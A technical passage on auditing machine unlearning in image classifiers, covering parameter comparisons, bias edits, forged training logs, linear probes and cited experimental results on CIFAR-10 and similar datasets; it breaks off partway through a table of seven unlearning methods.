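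Another of their attacks uses a small set of training images to train new classification heads on the model's features, then compares the new parameters with those of the existing head. With one missing class, it averaged 91.6%, barely above the 90% that always answering "none" would score. With three missing classes, it reached 96%, while always answering "none" would score 70%.

The paper doesn't test the bias edit, and the noise method might fail on it. An edited network still has everything it learned about cats, so the attacker may be able to construct an input with a lead larger than $\beta$. The model would then classify that input as a cat with high confidence, and the attacker would conclude that the class was still there. The attacker would be right about what the network has learned, even though the owner had removed "cat" from its predictions on ordinary photographs.

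An earlier paper, *Learn What You Want to Unlearn* (2024), found the same kind of leak by comparing the model before and after unlearning. Its attack usually identified the class of the removed images, even when the owner had deleted only some of the class. Approximate unlearning methods leaked more than exact ones. An examiner with only the final model can't compare the two versions.

To find out whether the class is gone, the examiner has to test what the network can still do with its features. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) proposes a four-step audit that needs only the final model and the name of the forget class.

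1. The examiner generates random lists of numbers in place of image features and lets the head classify them.
2. For each retained class, the examiner keeps the lists that the head assigns to it most confidently, with that label. The least confident ones, which lie near the boundary with another class, get the forget class's label instead.
3. The examiner retrains only the head on these artificial examples and leaves the feature extractor frozen.
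4. Real test images then show whether the model recognises the forget class again, and whether it still recognises the others.

Retraining on the random lists can help even if they don't resemble real cats. If the network still separates cats from everything else, moving the forget class's weights roughly toward the features that real cats produce can restore some of the correct predictions.

Features learned without the class may also allow some recovery, so Dehghani and colleagues subtracted the score of a model retrained without that class. They tested established unlearning methods on three datasets and three kinds of network. Several unlearned models recovered the class substantially, and some recovered it better than the retrained model did.

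## What does comparing the parameters before and after show?

An examiner who has both the original and the unlearned model can subtract the original's parameters from the unlearned model's. After a bias edit, every difference is zero except at the forget class's bias, where it is $-\beta$. If the owner edited several classes, the bias of each edited class differs. The differences show which classes the owner suppressed and by how much, even when an edit is too small to stand out among the biases of a single model.

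### One number in eleven million

The table gives the count for a ResNet-18 of the kind used on CIFAR-10, with ten classes.

| Part of the network | Parameters | Changed by a bias edit | Changed by a head-only method | Changed by fine-tuning the whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 1,856 | 0 | 0 | nearly all |
| Block 1 | 147,968 | 0 | 0 | nearly all |
| Block 2 | 525,568 | 0 | 0 | nearly all |
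| Block 3 | 2,099,712 | 0 | 0 | nearly all |
| Block 4 | 8,393,728 | 0 | 0 | nearly all |
| Head, weights | 5,120 | 0 | up to 5,120 | nearly all |
| Head, biases | 10 | 1 | up to 10 | nearly all |
| Total | 11,173,962 | 1 | up to 5,130 | nearly all |

The bias edit changes about 0.000009% of the parameters. Ordinary training would instead change all ten class biases, because every training image gives each of them a gradient.

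The features depend only on the image and the feature extractor's parameters. If the before-and-after difference is zero for all of those parameters, both models compute the same features for every possible image, including images the examiner never tried. Any probe of the features would therefore give the same result on both models, so the examiner can prove that the forgetting is only apparent without running the network on any images.

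The comparison has to include the running averages and variances that the normalisation layers keep of their inputs, which gradient descent does not adjust. This ResNet-18 stores 9,600 of these values and uses them when classifying. If they change while the parameters stay frozen, the features change too.

A method that changes only the head can alter 5,130 parameters, or 0.05% of the total, and the same proof applies to it. Zheng and colleagues propose two such methods as improvements on the bias edit. One trains the head on the forget class with that class's bias gradient reversed, then repairs accuracy on the retained classes. The other adds a penalty when the forget class's bias falls too low. Both are meant to move the suppression from the biases into the weights, but the subtraction still gives zero for all 11,168,832 parameters of the feature extractor.

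### When nearly every number has changed

Fine-tuning the whole network changes almost every parameter, usually by a small amount. Any further training has a similar effect, even one more round on all ten classes, cats included, so the number of changed parameters doesn't show what the network lost.

Jeon and colleagues, for example, mapped models' features so that similar images lay close together. In a retrained network's map, images of the forget class were scattered over several clusters. The maps after random labelling and SalUn closely resembled the original model's, even though both methods had reduced forget accuracy to zero.

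The size of the change is also a poor guide. Researchers usually measure it as a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared parameter differences. A bias edit with $\beta = 15$ gives a distance of 15, while changing each of the network's 11 million parameters by 0.001 gives only 3.3. The bias edit's distance is more than four times as large, even though it leaves the features untouched.

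The distance between the two sets of parameters may still affect how easily forgotten material comes back. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) studied image classifiers that had unlearned individual training images. Fine-tuning on the retained data alone could raise accuracy on those images from around 50% to nearly 100%. A whole class should be harder to revive this way, because fine-tuning without examples of that class lowers its score.

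In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) tested a claim they attribute to Siddiqui and colleagues, that moving a model farther from the original makes such recovery harder. They found that in language models, which weights change matters more than distance. They treat a weight as important for the forget data if it is large and its input is more active on the forget data than on the retained data. Their score is high when an update concentrates on such weights and avoids those important for the retained data. Across 30 unlearned models, the score's rank correlation with the amount of recovered knowledge was −0.78, compared with −0.36 for distance. Random noise can also produce a large distance by ruining the model. However, the score only roughly ranks methods that change all the weights a little, as most fine-tuning does.

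### Distance to a retrained model

Another approach is to measure how far the unlearned model is from a retrained one. Andreou, Lanyon and colleagues (2026), in *SUPREME*, a software framework for comparing unlearning methods, define the layer-wise distance as

$$d = \sqrt{\sum_{l=1}^{L} \sum_{i=1}^{n_l} \left(w_u^{l,i} - w_r^{l,i}\right)^2}$$

Here $w_u^{l,i}$ is parameter $i$ in layer $l$ of the unlearned model, $w_r^{l,i}$ is the same parameter in the retrained model, and $n_l$ is the number of parameters in the layer. Despite its name, the measure combines all the layers into one number, so it doesn't show where the models differ. The framework treats a smaller distance as better unlearning.

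Andreou and colleagues tried it on photographs of 105 celebrities. They removed five people, one at a time, and repeated everything with ten random seeds, which fix the random choices in a training run, such as the initial weights and the order of the images. The table gives forget accuracy as a percentage, and the retrained model's is zero.

| Method | ResNet-18: distance | ResNet-18: forget accuracy | Vision transformer: distance | Vision transformer: forget accuracy |
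|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 31.52 | 29.22 | 105.29 | 0.03 |
| Selective dampening (SSD) | 31.55 | 1.97 | 63.38 | 0.00 |
| Loss-free SSD | 31.56 | 0.00 | 86.77 | 0.00 |
| Bad teacher | 31.72 | 0.26 | 33.97 | 17.90 |
| Random labelling | 31.98 | 0.00 | 36.92 | 0.00 |
| UNSIR | 32.25 | 89.44 | 39.38 | 35.52 |

For both networks, the method whose parameters were closest to the retrained model's still recognised many images of the removed people. On ResNet-18, the distances differ by at most 0.73, although forget accuracy ranges from 0 to 89%.

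A small bias edit would hardly change the measure. Suppose the original model is at a distance of 32 from the retrained one, roughly the distance in this experiment, and their biases for the forget class are almost equal. Subtracting 15 from that bias raises the distance to $\sqrt{32^2 + 15^2}$, or about 35.3, and subtracting 5 raises it only to 32.4.

Jeon and colleagues call parameter distances computationally demanding and unreliable because training is random. Two genuinely retrained models can have very different parameters if their seeds differ, although both meet the standard for unlearning. To interpret a distance of 31.5, an examiner therefore needs to know the distances between several retrained models. Andreou and colleagues do not report these. They average over ten seeds, which makes their figures more stable but doesn't show how far apart retrained models are from one another.

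The examiner may not have even one retrained model. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) argues that, for this reason, definitions based on a retrained model are generally impossible to audit, and proposes a statistical test of the outputs instead. This test is easier to carry out, but it has the same weakness as other methods that judge a network by its outputs.

### Different parameters, same classifier

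Two networks can have different parameters and still compute exactly the same function. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, survey the transformations that change parameters without changing the output. The simplest is to swap two neurons in the same layer together with all their connections. The output stays the same, but every number that moved counts towards the distance between the two sets of parameters. In layers followed by batch normalisation, multiplying all of a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number also has no effect on the output, because the normalisation undoes it. Nothing makes two training runs settle on the same order or scale.

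The head's biases can also change without affecting the classifier's output. Adding the same constant to every bias shifts every logit equally, and softmax cancels the shift, as it does in linear filtration. Biases of 0.3, 0.1 and −0.4 therefore give the same probabilities as biases of 5.3, 5.1 and 4.6. Because the biases affect the probabilities only through their differences, the examiner should compare those differences in the two models as well as the raw values.

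Weights can suppress a class just as a bias can, so ordinary-looking biases are not evidence that the class was removed. Subtracting the old parameters from the new ones also shows whether the owner changed only the head's weights.

### Why the final parameters cannot prove unlearning

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues, more fundamentally, that examining the final parameters cannot establish that a model has unlearned its data, because training with or without the data can produce the same parameters.

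The argument starts from a single training step, which depends only on the average gradient of a batch. Suppose a model has one parameter, and two images give gradients of 2 and 4, while two other images give 1 and 5. Both pairs average 3, so with a learning rate of 0.1 either pair would lower the parameter by 0.3, and nobody could tell from the result which pair the developer used.

The next step extends this to a whole training run. A developer can keep a log that records the parameters after each step and the batch that produced them. A verifier checks the log by repeating the steps and accepts it if the recomputed parameters $g(w_t, x_t)$ are close enough to the recorded ones:

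$$\lVert w_{t+1} - g(w_t, x_t) \rVert \le \epsilon$$

The tolerance $\epsilon$ is necessary because different hardware rounds numbers slightly differently. If every batch containing a deleted image can be replaced by a batch without it that gives almost the same step, then two valid logs lead to the same final parameters, and only one of them contains the image. If unlearning is defined by parameters alone, the image has already been unlearned before anyone changes the model. Thudi and colleagues call this replacement forging. They prove that suitable batches exist under certain assumptions and find some in experiments.

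They conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure. A model's owner can only claim to have run a particular algorithm, and an outsider has to be able to check that claim.

The argument is strongest for a few images among many similar ones. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* that the proof assumes very large batches and two datasets drawn from the same distribution. A dataset without any cats does not come from the same distribution as one with them. The bias gradient also makes an existing log harder to reinterpret as training without cats, though this helps only an examiner who has the log. Without weight decay, gradient descent on batches without cats can only lower the cat bias, so such a batch cannot account for a step where the log shows that bias rising. The bias must rise at times if it ends near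 where it began.

Real forgetting, as defined here, concerns what a model's features contain, which an examiner can test without knowing the model's history. Thudi and colleagues are concerned instead with what the model was trained on.

A parameter comparison can therefore refute a claim but not confirm one. If the feature extractor is identical to the original, the owner's claim that the class is gone from the features is false. A claim to have retrained from scratch is also false, because no new run would reproduce 11 million numbers exactly. If all the numbers differ, either claim may be true, but the comparison provides no evidence that the features have lost the class.

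### Checking the procedure instead

Suliman and colleagues later tested how serious the threat of forged logs is. They repeated training steps to measure the errors that hardware and software normally cause, then compared these with the errors left by existing forging attacks. The attacks' errors were often several orders of magnitude larger, so a verifier who sets the tolerance near the normal level would catch them. In theory, infinitely many batches may give exactly the same gradient, but their images also need valid pixel values and labels. Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding such batches may be computationally infeasible even for simple models.

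*The Measure of Deception* (2025) supports this with a proof that, under certain assumptions, a randomly drawn data point is extremely unlikely to work as a replacement. The proof does not cover data engineered for the purpose, which a dishonest owner would use.

With an ordinary log, the owner also has to show the verifier the training data. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this by letting someone prove that they carried out a calculation correctly without revealing its inputs. *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies them to training by gradient descent, using a bit mask to select which data are used. It can prove the removal of single images or whole classes, and includes defences against forging.

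According to *ZK-APEX* (2025), earlier cryptographic proofs of unlearning are impractical to generate because they verify full retraining, and they are vulnerable to an owner who picks retained examples whose gradients imitate those of the deleted ones. A valid proof also covers only the model that the owner submitted. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), no mechanism verified that this was the model serving users.

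Certified unlearning takes a different route and proves a property of the algorithm mathematically. In its strictest form, it requires that for any set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[\text{unlearned model} \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[\text{reference model} \in S]$$

and the same with the two models exchanged. The reference is a model produced from the retained data alone. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, no outcome can be more than about 11% likelier under one procedure than under the other.

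*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) tests such claims by experiment. An auditor randomly chooses about half of a set of candidate batches, trains a model on them along with the retained data, and then unlearns them. The auditor then tries to guess from the unlearned model which batches were included. Guessing better than chance over repeated runs gives a lower bound on $\varepsilon$. The bounds were very small for algorithms with a mathematical guarantee, but frequently exceeded 50 or 60 for fine-tuning, gradient ascent and other methods without one. At $\varepsilon = 50$, the definition allows one outcome to be $5 \times 10^{21}$ times as likely as the other, which is effectively no protection. A high bound refutes a claimed guarantee, but a low one may only mean that the auditor guessed badly. An examiner who has only two finished models cannot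 run this test, because it requires repeating the owner's training and unlearning many times.

Such an examiner can compare how the two models process the same images. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, measure four changes in an image's features:

- which features respond most strongly
- how far the whole list of features has turned in direction
- which reference images are its nearest neighbours
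- how close it still is to other images of its class

Ordinary training also changes features, so the verifier compares the forget images with an equal number of retained ones. The verifier accepts the claim only if at least two of the four measures changed more for the forget images than random regrouping of the images would explain.

A bias edit changes none of the four, so it should fail the test. In tests on removing whole classes, the verifier was right 98.9% of the time on average, and it rejected 99.5% of models whose owners had adjusted only the outputs. But those tests included the unlearning method SalUn, which left the forget class's features similar to what they were before in Jeon and colleagues' experiment. Passing the test shows that the forget images' features changed more than those of other images, but those features may still be enough to recognise the class.

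## Is the class still in the features, and how is that measured?

An examiner who can run the feature extractor can test directly whether its features are enough to recognise the class. The usual tests don't use the classification head, so a bias edit can't affect their results. The scores are harder to interpret, because a network that never saw the class also produces features that help to identify it, and because the score depends on how many labelled pictures of the class the examiner uses.

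### The linear probe

A linear probe replaces the network's head with a new one. Gao and colleagues apply it to unlearned networks in four steps.

1. The examiner freezes the feature extractor and discards the head.
2. The examiner runs labelled images of every class through the feature extractor, including the forget class, and stores each image's features with its correct label.
3. The examiner trains a new linear layer to predict the labels from the features.
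4. The examiner uses the new layer to classify test images and records the share of forget-class images it gets right.

Step 3 trains only the new layer's weights and biases, using the usual cross-entropy loss. Because the features are fixed, this loss has no false minimum where training could get stuck, so the result depends little on the starting values.

The probe is limited to a linear layer because a large enough network could learn to recognise cats from the pixels alone, so its success would not be evidence about the feature extractor. A linear layer can succeed only if some weighted sum of the features separates cats from the other classes. If it fails, the features may still contain the class in a form that only a more flexible classifier could use.

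### The nearest class mean

A simpler test needs no training. The examiner averages the features of the $N_k$ training images in each class $k$, again including the forget class, and assigns each test image to the class with the closest average:

$$\mu_k = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}\phi(x_i), \qquad \hat{y}(x) = \arg\min_k \lVert \phi(x) - \mu_k \rVert$$

The nearest-mean test works well when the images of a class cluster tightly around their average. A linear probe can also separate classes that are more spread out. Suppose a network has only two features. They are equal in every cat picture, as in (1, 1) or (9, 9), and the first is 2 larger than the second in every dog picture. A linear probe can classify every picture correctly by subtracting one feature from the other. But if the averages are (5, 5) for cats and (7, 5) for dogs, the nearest-mean test mistakes the cat at (9, 9) for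 a dog, because it is 5.7 from the cat average and only 4.5 from the dog average.

A network can therefore do badly on the nearest-mean test even though its features still separate the class perfectly.

### The information difference index

Both of these tests use only the final features. The information difference index of Jeon and colleagues also covers earlier layers. Each image gets a label $Y$, which is 1 for the forget class and 0 for everything else. For each layer $\ell$, the method estimates the mutual information $I(Z_\ell; Y)$, which is how much the layer's features $Z_\ell$ reduce the uncertainty about $Y$.

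Calculating mutual information exactly is impractical with so many features, so Jeon and colleagues estimate it by training a network to score how well a label $y$ fits a list of features $z$. The score is $s(z,y)$, and for a batch of $K$ images the estimate is

$$\hat{I} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \frac{e^{s(z_k,\,y_k)}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s(z_k,\,y_j)}}$$

The fraction compares the score for an image's own label with the average score over all the labels in the batch. If the features contain no information about the label, the image's own label scores no better than the others, so the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is zero.

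Suppose instead that the features identify the class perfectly and a tenth of the batch belongs to it. For an image of the forget class, only a tenth of the labels match, so the fraction can reach 10. For any other image, nine tenths of the labels match, so it can reach 1/0.9, or about 1.11. The estimate is then $0.1 \ln 10 + 0.9 \ln 1.11$, or about 0.325, the highest possible value for a label with these proportions.

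To examine layer $\ell$, Jeon and colleagues freeze the network up to that layer. For the scoring network they reuse the design of the remaining layers, but with new random weights that they train from scratch. They then add up the estimates over the layers (in practice, over blocks of layers) and compare the unlearned model $u$ with the original model $o$ and the retrained model $r$:

$$\mathrm{IDI} = \frac{\sum_\ell \big( I(Z^{u}_\ell;Y) - I(Z^{r}_\ell;Y) \big)}{\sum_\ell \big( I(Z^{o}_\ell;Y) - I(Z^{r}_\ell;Y) \big)}$$

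The index is 0 for the retrained model and 1 for the original. If the estimates add up to 1.20 for the original, 1.00 for the retrained model and 1.15 for the unlearned one, the index is 0.15/0.20, or 0.75. A negative value means the unlearned model's features contain less information about the class than the retrained model's.

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the index was 0.94 for SalUn, 0.83 for random labelling, 0.67 for fine-tuning, 0.33 for gradient ascent and −0.06 for SCRUB. These values don't carry over to other networks. When Jeon and colleagues removed five classes from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, fine-tuning scored 0.10 and SCRUB 0.52.

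The estimate measures how much information about the class the scoring network extracts, which can be less than the features contain. The pixels of a clear photograph already identify its class, so even an untrained network could pass on nearly all of that information in a scrambled form. The index is therefore closer to a series of probes at different depths than to a count of what the classifier has stored.

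It also requires a retrained model as the reference. If none is available, Jeon and colleagues suggest using another unlearned model, but a score of zero then only means that the two models are equally good or bad.

### Why a bias edit scores the same as the original

Like every head-only method, including head distillation, the bias edit leaves every layer's features unchanged, so all three tests give the same results as they would on the original model.

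- The linear probe trains on the same features with the same labels, so it arrives at the same weights and the same accuracy.
- The class means are the same, and so is every distance to them.
- The mutual information is the same at every layer, so the numerator of the index equals the denominator and the index is exactly 1.

Small differences can appear if the examiner trains the probes with different random seeds. Using the same seed and settings for both models removes them.

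In Gao and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, the original networks correctly classified 93.98% of the forget class's test images using their own final layers. A large enough bias edit would reduce this to zero, but a linear probe would still correctly classify 94.02% and the nearest-mean test 93.99%, the same as before the edit.

### A class the network never saw

Gao and colleagues removed each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes in turn from a ResNet-18 and averaged the results. The table gives the percentage of the forget class's test images recognised in each test. Among the methods in the table, UNSIR uses specially generated noise to damage the network's ability to recognise the class, then repairs the network on the retained data. NegGrad+ combines gradient ascent on the forget data with ordinary training on the rest. The SVD method finds directions in the features that are typical of the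 class and suppresses them in the weights, without training.

| Model | Own head | Linear probe | Nearest class mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.98 | 94.02 | 93.99 |
| SalUn | 0.00 | 92.57 | 93.70 |
| Random labelling | 0.00 | 92.49 | 80.25 |
| UNSIR | 0.48 | 85.29 | 62.72 |
| Retrained | 0.00 | 77.35 | 47.06 |
| SCRUB | 0.00 | 74.79 | 55.30 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.00 | 67.09 | 52.00 |
| SVD | 0.00 | 61.80 | 34.54 |

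After SalUn, the probe recognised the class almost as well as in the original model. Gao and colleagues also tracked random labelling as it removed the airplane class. Forget accuracy dropped to nearly zero within the first few iterations, but the probe and nearest-mean scores hardly changed throughout.

The 77.35% for the retrained model is surprising because its training data had no images of the class. Gao and colleagues attribute it to the transferability of features, meaning that what a network learns for one task is often useful for another. A network trained without cats can still learn about fur and ears from dogs and deer. The probe, whose training data include 5,000 labelled cats, can then learn how cats combine these features.

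A probe's score therefore reflects both what the network learned about the class and what the probe learned during the test. The retrained model is the right baseline because it shows how well a probe can score when the network has never seen the class. Chance, about 10% with ten classes, is too strict a standard, since even complete retraining would fail it. Measured against the retrained model, SalUn's probe score is 15 points too high and NegGrad+'s is 10 points lower than necessary.

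Comparing a probe's accuracy only with the original model's is misleading for the same reason. *ESC Erasing Space Concept for Knowledge Deletion* (2025) divides the probe's accuracy on the forgotten training images by the original model's accuracy and calls the result the knowledge retention rate. On Gao and colleagues' test results, this rate would be 82% for the retrained model, even though it was never trained on the class.

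The two tests in the table also disagree about some methods. SCRUB and NegGrad+ score lower than the retrained model on the linear probe, which suggests that they removed enough of the class from the features, but they score higher on the nearest-mean test, which suggests that they did not. SVD is the only method in the table that scores below the retrained model on both tests.

On larger datasets, retraining without a single class may not give a usable baseline. On CIFAR-100, the probe recognised 85.2% of the forget class in retrained models and 75.0% in the original ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, the retrained models scored 71.2% on the nearest-mean test and the original ones 60.0%. These averages cover only five classes per dataset, with 100 or 50 test images each, so chance may have contributed to the differences. Accuracy on one class also ignores false alarms, so a probe can score higher by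 assigning doubtful images to the forget class, even if it then misclassifies a few images from other classes.

Removing more classes makes the contrast between retrained and original models clearer. With ten CIFAR-100 classes removed, the probe scored 60.9% on retrained models and 75.9% on the original ones. With twenty Tiny-ImageNet classes removed, the scores were 30.4% and 66.1%. When more classes are missing, the retrained network has fewer related classes to learn from, and the probe also has to tell the missing classes apart.

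### How many labelled pictures the test uses

Jeon and colleagues found a much larger difference on CIFAR-10 by training the new head on less data, a random 2% of the training images (1,000 images, or about 100 per class). The head correctly classified at most 41% of forget-class images when it used the retrained model's features, but more than 82% when it used features from SalUn, random labelling or the bad-teacher method.

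Training the probe on a small set makes the test more sensitive to how the network already arranges the images. A few labelled examples are enough to locate pictures of cats if they form a tight cluster, but the probe needs many to find a boundary around them if they are scattered among the other classes. With thousands of examples it can often find that boundary, which raises the retrained model's score.

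*Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (Habbati, Merlo and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of examples to five. Its prototype recovery test averages the features of five pictures from the forget class and measures what share of the class's other pictures are close enough to this average to be recognised. On CIFAR-10, the test recognised 94.3% of the class in the original model, 93.2% after SalUn, 41.5% in the retrained model and 25.5% in an untrained network. The untrained network does better than guessing because its random weights pass on simple properties such as colour and texture.

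They also ran linear probes on the same models, which recognised 98.0% of the forget class after SalUn and 91.8% after retraining. The two models differ by 6 points on the probe and 52 on the other test. The probe figures are higher than Gao and colleagues' and may come from an easier task, in which the probe only had to decide whether an image belonged to the forget class. On CIFAR-100, the probe recognised 92.5% of the forget class after SalUn, although networks in the same experiments classified only 72–74% of images from the retained classes correctly.

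An examiner can also use too few examples of the forgotten classes. In *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) removed 20 of the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 from a small vision transformer, then trained new heads on the retained data alone. With these heads, every unlearning method had a forget accuracy of 0.0%, including influence unlearning, which estimates mathematically how the parameters would change without the forget data. Influence unlearning had hardly changed the model in this experiment, and the model's own head still recognised 100% of the forgotten training images.

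As in retraining, a head trained without images of a class learns not to predict it, whatever the features contain. Habbati and colleagues likewise expect a score of zero when they retrain only the head without labels for the forget class. This test can't detect a bias edit because it would also give zero with the original model's features.

The table compares SalUn with retraining as the number of labelled pictures grows. The experiments also differ in other ways, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

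| Test | Labelled pictures of the forget class | After SalUn | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| New head, Dolgova and colleagues | none | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Prototype recovery, Habbati and colleagues | 5 | 93.2% | 41.5% |
| New head, Jeon and colleagues | about 100 | over 82% | at most 41% |
| Linear probe, Gao and colleagues | 5,000 | 92.6% | 77.4% |

An owner could choose the number of training pictures that gives a favourable result. Every network passes if there are none, and if there are thousands, the owner can point to the retrained model's high score and argue that the remaining difference is small. A fair report would give the scores of the original and retrained models on the same test, preferably for several training-set sizes.

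### When the class centre moves

A few-shot test can also fail to detect a class that a linear probe still detects. On CIFAR-100, Habbati and colleagues' prototype test recognised 25.5% of the forget class after both SalUn and retraining, compared with 67.9% in the original model and 22.4% in an untrained network. But the linear probe still scored 92.5% after SalUn and 87.4% after retraining.

To find the cause, Habbati and colleagues repeated the unlearning with the network's last block and head frozen, so only earlier layers could change. Forget accuracy still fell to between 0 and 4%. This time, prototype recovery on CIFAR-100 remained at 59.0%, while the probe scored 92.2%, almost the same as after SalUn. Changes to the last block had evidently rearranged the features of the class's pictures enough to make the prototype test fail, without making the class much harder to separate from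 the rest.

The prototype scores on CIFAR-100 also varied a lot between classes, with a standard deviation of about 13 points. Habbati and colleagues estimate that they would have needed around 40 classes instead of ten to compare the methods reliably. They consider the linear probe the better test on this dataset.

### An audit where the features are already shared

In some systems, outsiders routinely receive the features. In vertical federated learning, for example, several organisations hold different parts of the same records. Each computes features from its own part and sends them to the organisation that holds the labels and runs the classifier. Editing the classifier does not alter these features.

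Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?*, tested unlearning in this setting on seven datasets, six of them made up of images or 3D shapes. Each of two parties received half of the input. The researchers trained a linear probe to decide only whether an input belonged to the forget class, and defined the forgetting gap as the unlearned model's score minus the retrained model's:

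$$\Delta = \mathrm{LPR}(\text{unlearned}) - \mathrm{LPR}(\text{retrained})$$

Here linear probe recovery (LPR) is the probe's accuracy on this yes-or-no question. On six of the datasets, retrained models scored between 54% and 83%, including 82.8% on CIFAR-10. Yu and colleagues conclude that a probe's score means little without this baseline. Their CIFAR-10 figure isn't comparable to Gao and colleagues' 77.35%, because random guessing gives about 50% on a balanced yes-or-no question and 10% when choosing among ten classes.

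The seventh dataset, MNIST, gave no useful comparison. Every method scored above 97%, including retraining, because handwritten digits are so easy to tell apart.

The clearest case of apparent forgetting came from chest X-rays of patients with COVID-19 and other conditions. Boundary Unlearning, a method that shifts the classifier's decision boundary, reduced forget accuracy to 0%, but the probe still scored 94.7%, 15.4 points above the retrained model. On CIFAR-10 the gap was 4.0 points. Longer training, to 20 passes through the data, shrank the CIFAR-10 gap to 0.6 points, but retained accuracy fell to 21.8%. On the X-rays the gap stayed at about 15 points throughout.

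A low probe score can also come from a damaged network. On CIFAR-10, UNSIR's probe score was 13.3 points below the retrained model's in this study, but its accuracy on the retained classes had also fallen to 23.3%. The negative gap therefore doesn't show that UNSIR selectively removed one class.

Linear probes can't verify the deletion of individual images. When Yu and colleagues removed a random 5% or 10% of the training images instead of a class, the probe scored close to 50% for every method, including retraining. Networks arrange their features by class, but training on a particular cat picture leaves no comparable pattern for a linear probe to find.

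### Mapping the features back

Researchers often compare two networks with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly they arrange the same set of images. A score of 1 means the arrangements are identical apart from rotation and overall scale. CKA can't replace a probe, because a single similarity score doesn't show whether the changes affect the forgotten class. In Yu and colleagues' X-ray experiments, the retrained model scored 0.981 against the original and Boundary Unlearning scored 0.957. Boundary Unlearning's features therefore differed more from the original's, yet the forgotten class was much easier to recognise in them than in the retrained model's.

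Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *One-Point Contraction*, test whether a simple calculation can undo the changes. The examiner runs the same held-out images through the original and the unlearned feature extractors, $\phi_o$ and $\phi_u$, and finds the matrix $M$ that best converts the unlearned features back into the original ones:

$$M = \arg\min_{A} \sum_i \lVert \phi_o(x_i) - A\,\phi_u(x_i) \rVert^2$$

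This is an ordinary least-squares problem, and solving it took about six seconds. The examiner then gives the converted features to the original model's head and measures forget accuracy again. Across 14 unlearning methods on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos, this restored forget accuracy to within 5–15% of the original model's.

The converted features give class $k$ the logit

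$$w_k^\top M \phi_u(x) + b_k = (M^\top w_k)^\top \phi_u(x) + b_k$$

which is a linear function of the unlearned features. The whole procedure is therefore another linear probe, but one that learns from the original model instead of from labels. After a bias edit, the features need no conversion at all.

Jung and colleagues describe the held-out images as separate from the forgotten data. But the forget set consists of training images, so the held-out set may still contain other images of the same classes. The procedure also requires the original model, and anyone who has that model can already use it to recognise the class, so the procedure is more useful for diagnosis than as an attack.

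As with other probes, the score needs a baseline. An earlier version of the paper, *OPC* (2025), tested 12 methods after removing three classes and found that the map recovered some accuracy even from a retrained model, though less than from most unlearned models. The map can approximate the original features for the missing classes by combining the retrained network's general features.

### Features in later use

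Dolgova and colleagues explain mathematically why training a head can reveal differences that the current outputs hide. Suppose that a retrained model and an unlearned one give identical outputs on a set of images, and someone trains both heads for one step on image $x_i$. Because the outputs are identical, so is the gradient $g_i$ of the loss with respect to them. Leaving out the biases, the step changes a model's outputs on another image $x$ by

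$$\Delta z(x) = -\eta\, \big(\phi(x_i)^\top \phi(x)\big)\, g_i$$

The product in brackets measures how similar the two images are in that model's features. If the product differs between the models, their outputs differ after a single step.

Suppose $x_i$ and $x$ are both cats and the product is 200 in the unlearned model but 120 in the retrained one. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a "cat" probability close to zero, one step on $x_i$ raises the cat logit for $x$ by about 2.0 in the unlearned model and 1.2 in the retrained one. Dolgova and colleagues prove that the two models can keep agreeing after every such step only if these products match for all pairs of images in the set.

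They then trained new heads on the retained data plus half of the forget examples, and measured accuracy on the whole forget set. Except for the original model and influence unlearning, the methods whose features differed most from the retrained model's also tended to differ most from it in accuracy. Their accuracy could be higher or lower, so an unlearned model may relearn the classes better or worse than a retrained model.

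A transfer test checks for this kind of damage on a new task. Dolgova and colleagues froze each network's features and trained a new head to recognise 102 kinds of flowers. The retrained model reached 90.3%, SalUn 80.4% and random labelling 75.5%. To test whether missing features caused the loss, they added back the retrained model's features that SalUn lacked, and this recovered most of the difference. Adding random features did not have the same effect.

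All the networks in this experiment, including the retrained model, started from a network already trained on ImageNet-21k, an image collection much larger than CIFAR-100. The researchers removed the forgotten classes only from the later training on CIFAR-100, so the retrained model's features may include things learned earlier from pictures of the same or similar objects.

Good transfer isn't evidence of forgetting. The original model scored 89.7% on the flowers, within 0.6 points of the retrained model. Influence unlearning had barely changed the original model, and the resulting model scored the same as the original. The original model with a bias edit would also score 89.7%.

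## Do published unlearning methods work mainly through the last layer?

A method that trains the whole network can lower a class's score by changing the class's bias, the head's weights or the features. In the networks with published figures, the bias contributes little. Changes to the head's weights and biases together are enough to pass the usual tests, and they seem to account for most of the effect in several methods.

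### Seven methods and two claims about the bias

Zheng and colleagues compared seven established methods. The table gives their results, in percent, for removing one CIFAR-10 class from a ResNet-18. The original network had a retained accuracy of 95.53% and a forget accuracy of 93.20%.

| Method | How it works | Retained accuracy | Forget accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | continues training on the retained images only | 93.93 | 0.00 |
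| NegGrad+ | increases the loss on the forget images while training normally on the rest | 92.17 | 8.10 |
| Random labelling | trains on the forget images with wrong labels | 95.57 | 0.00 |
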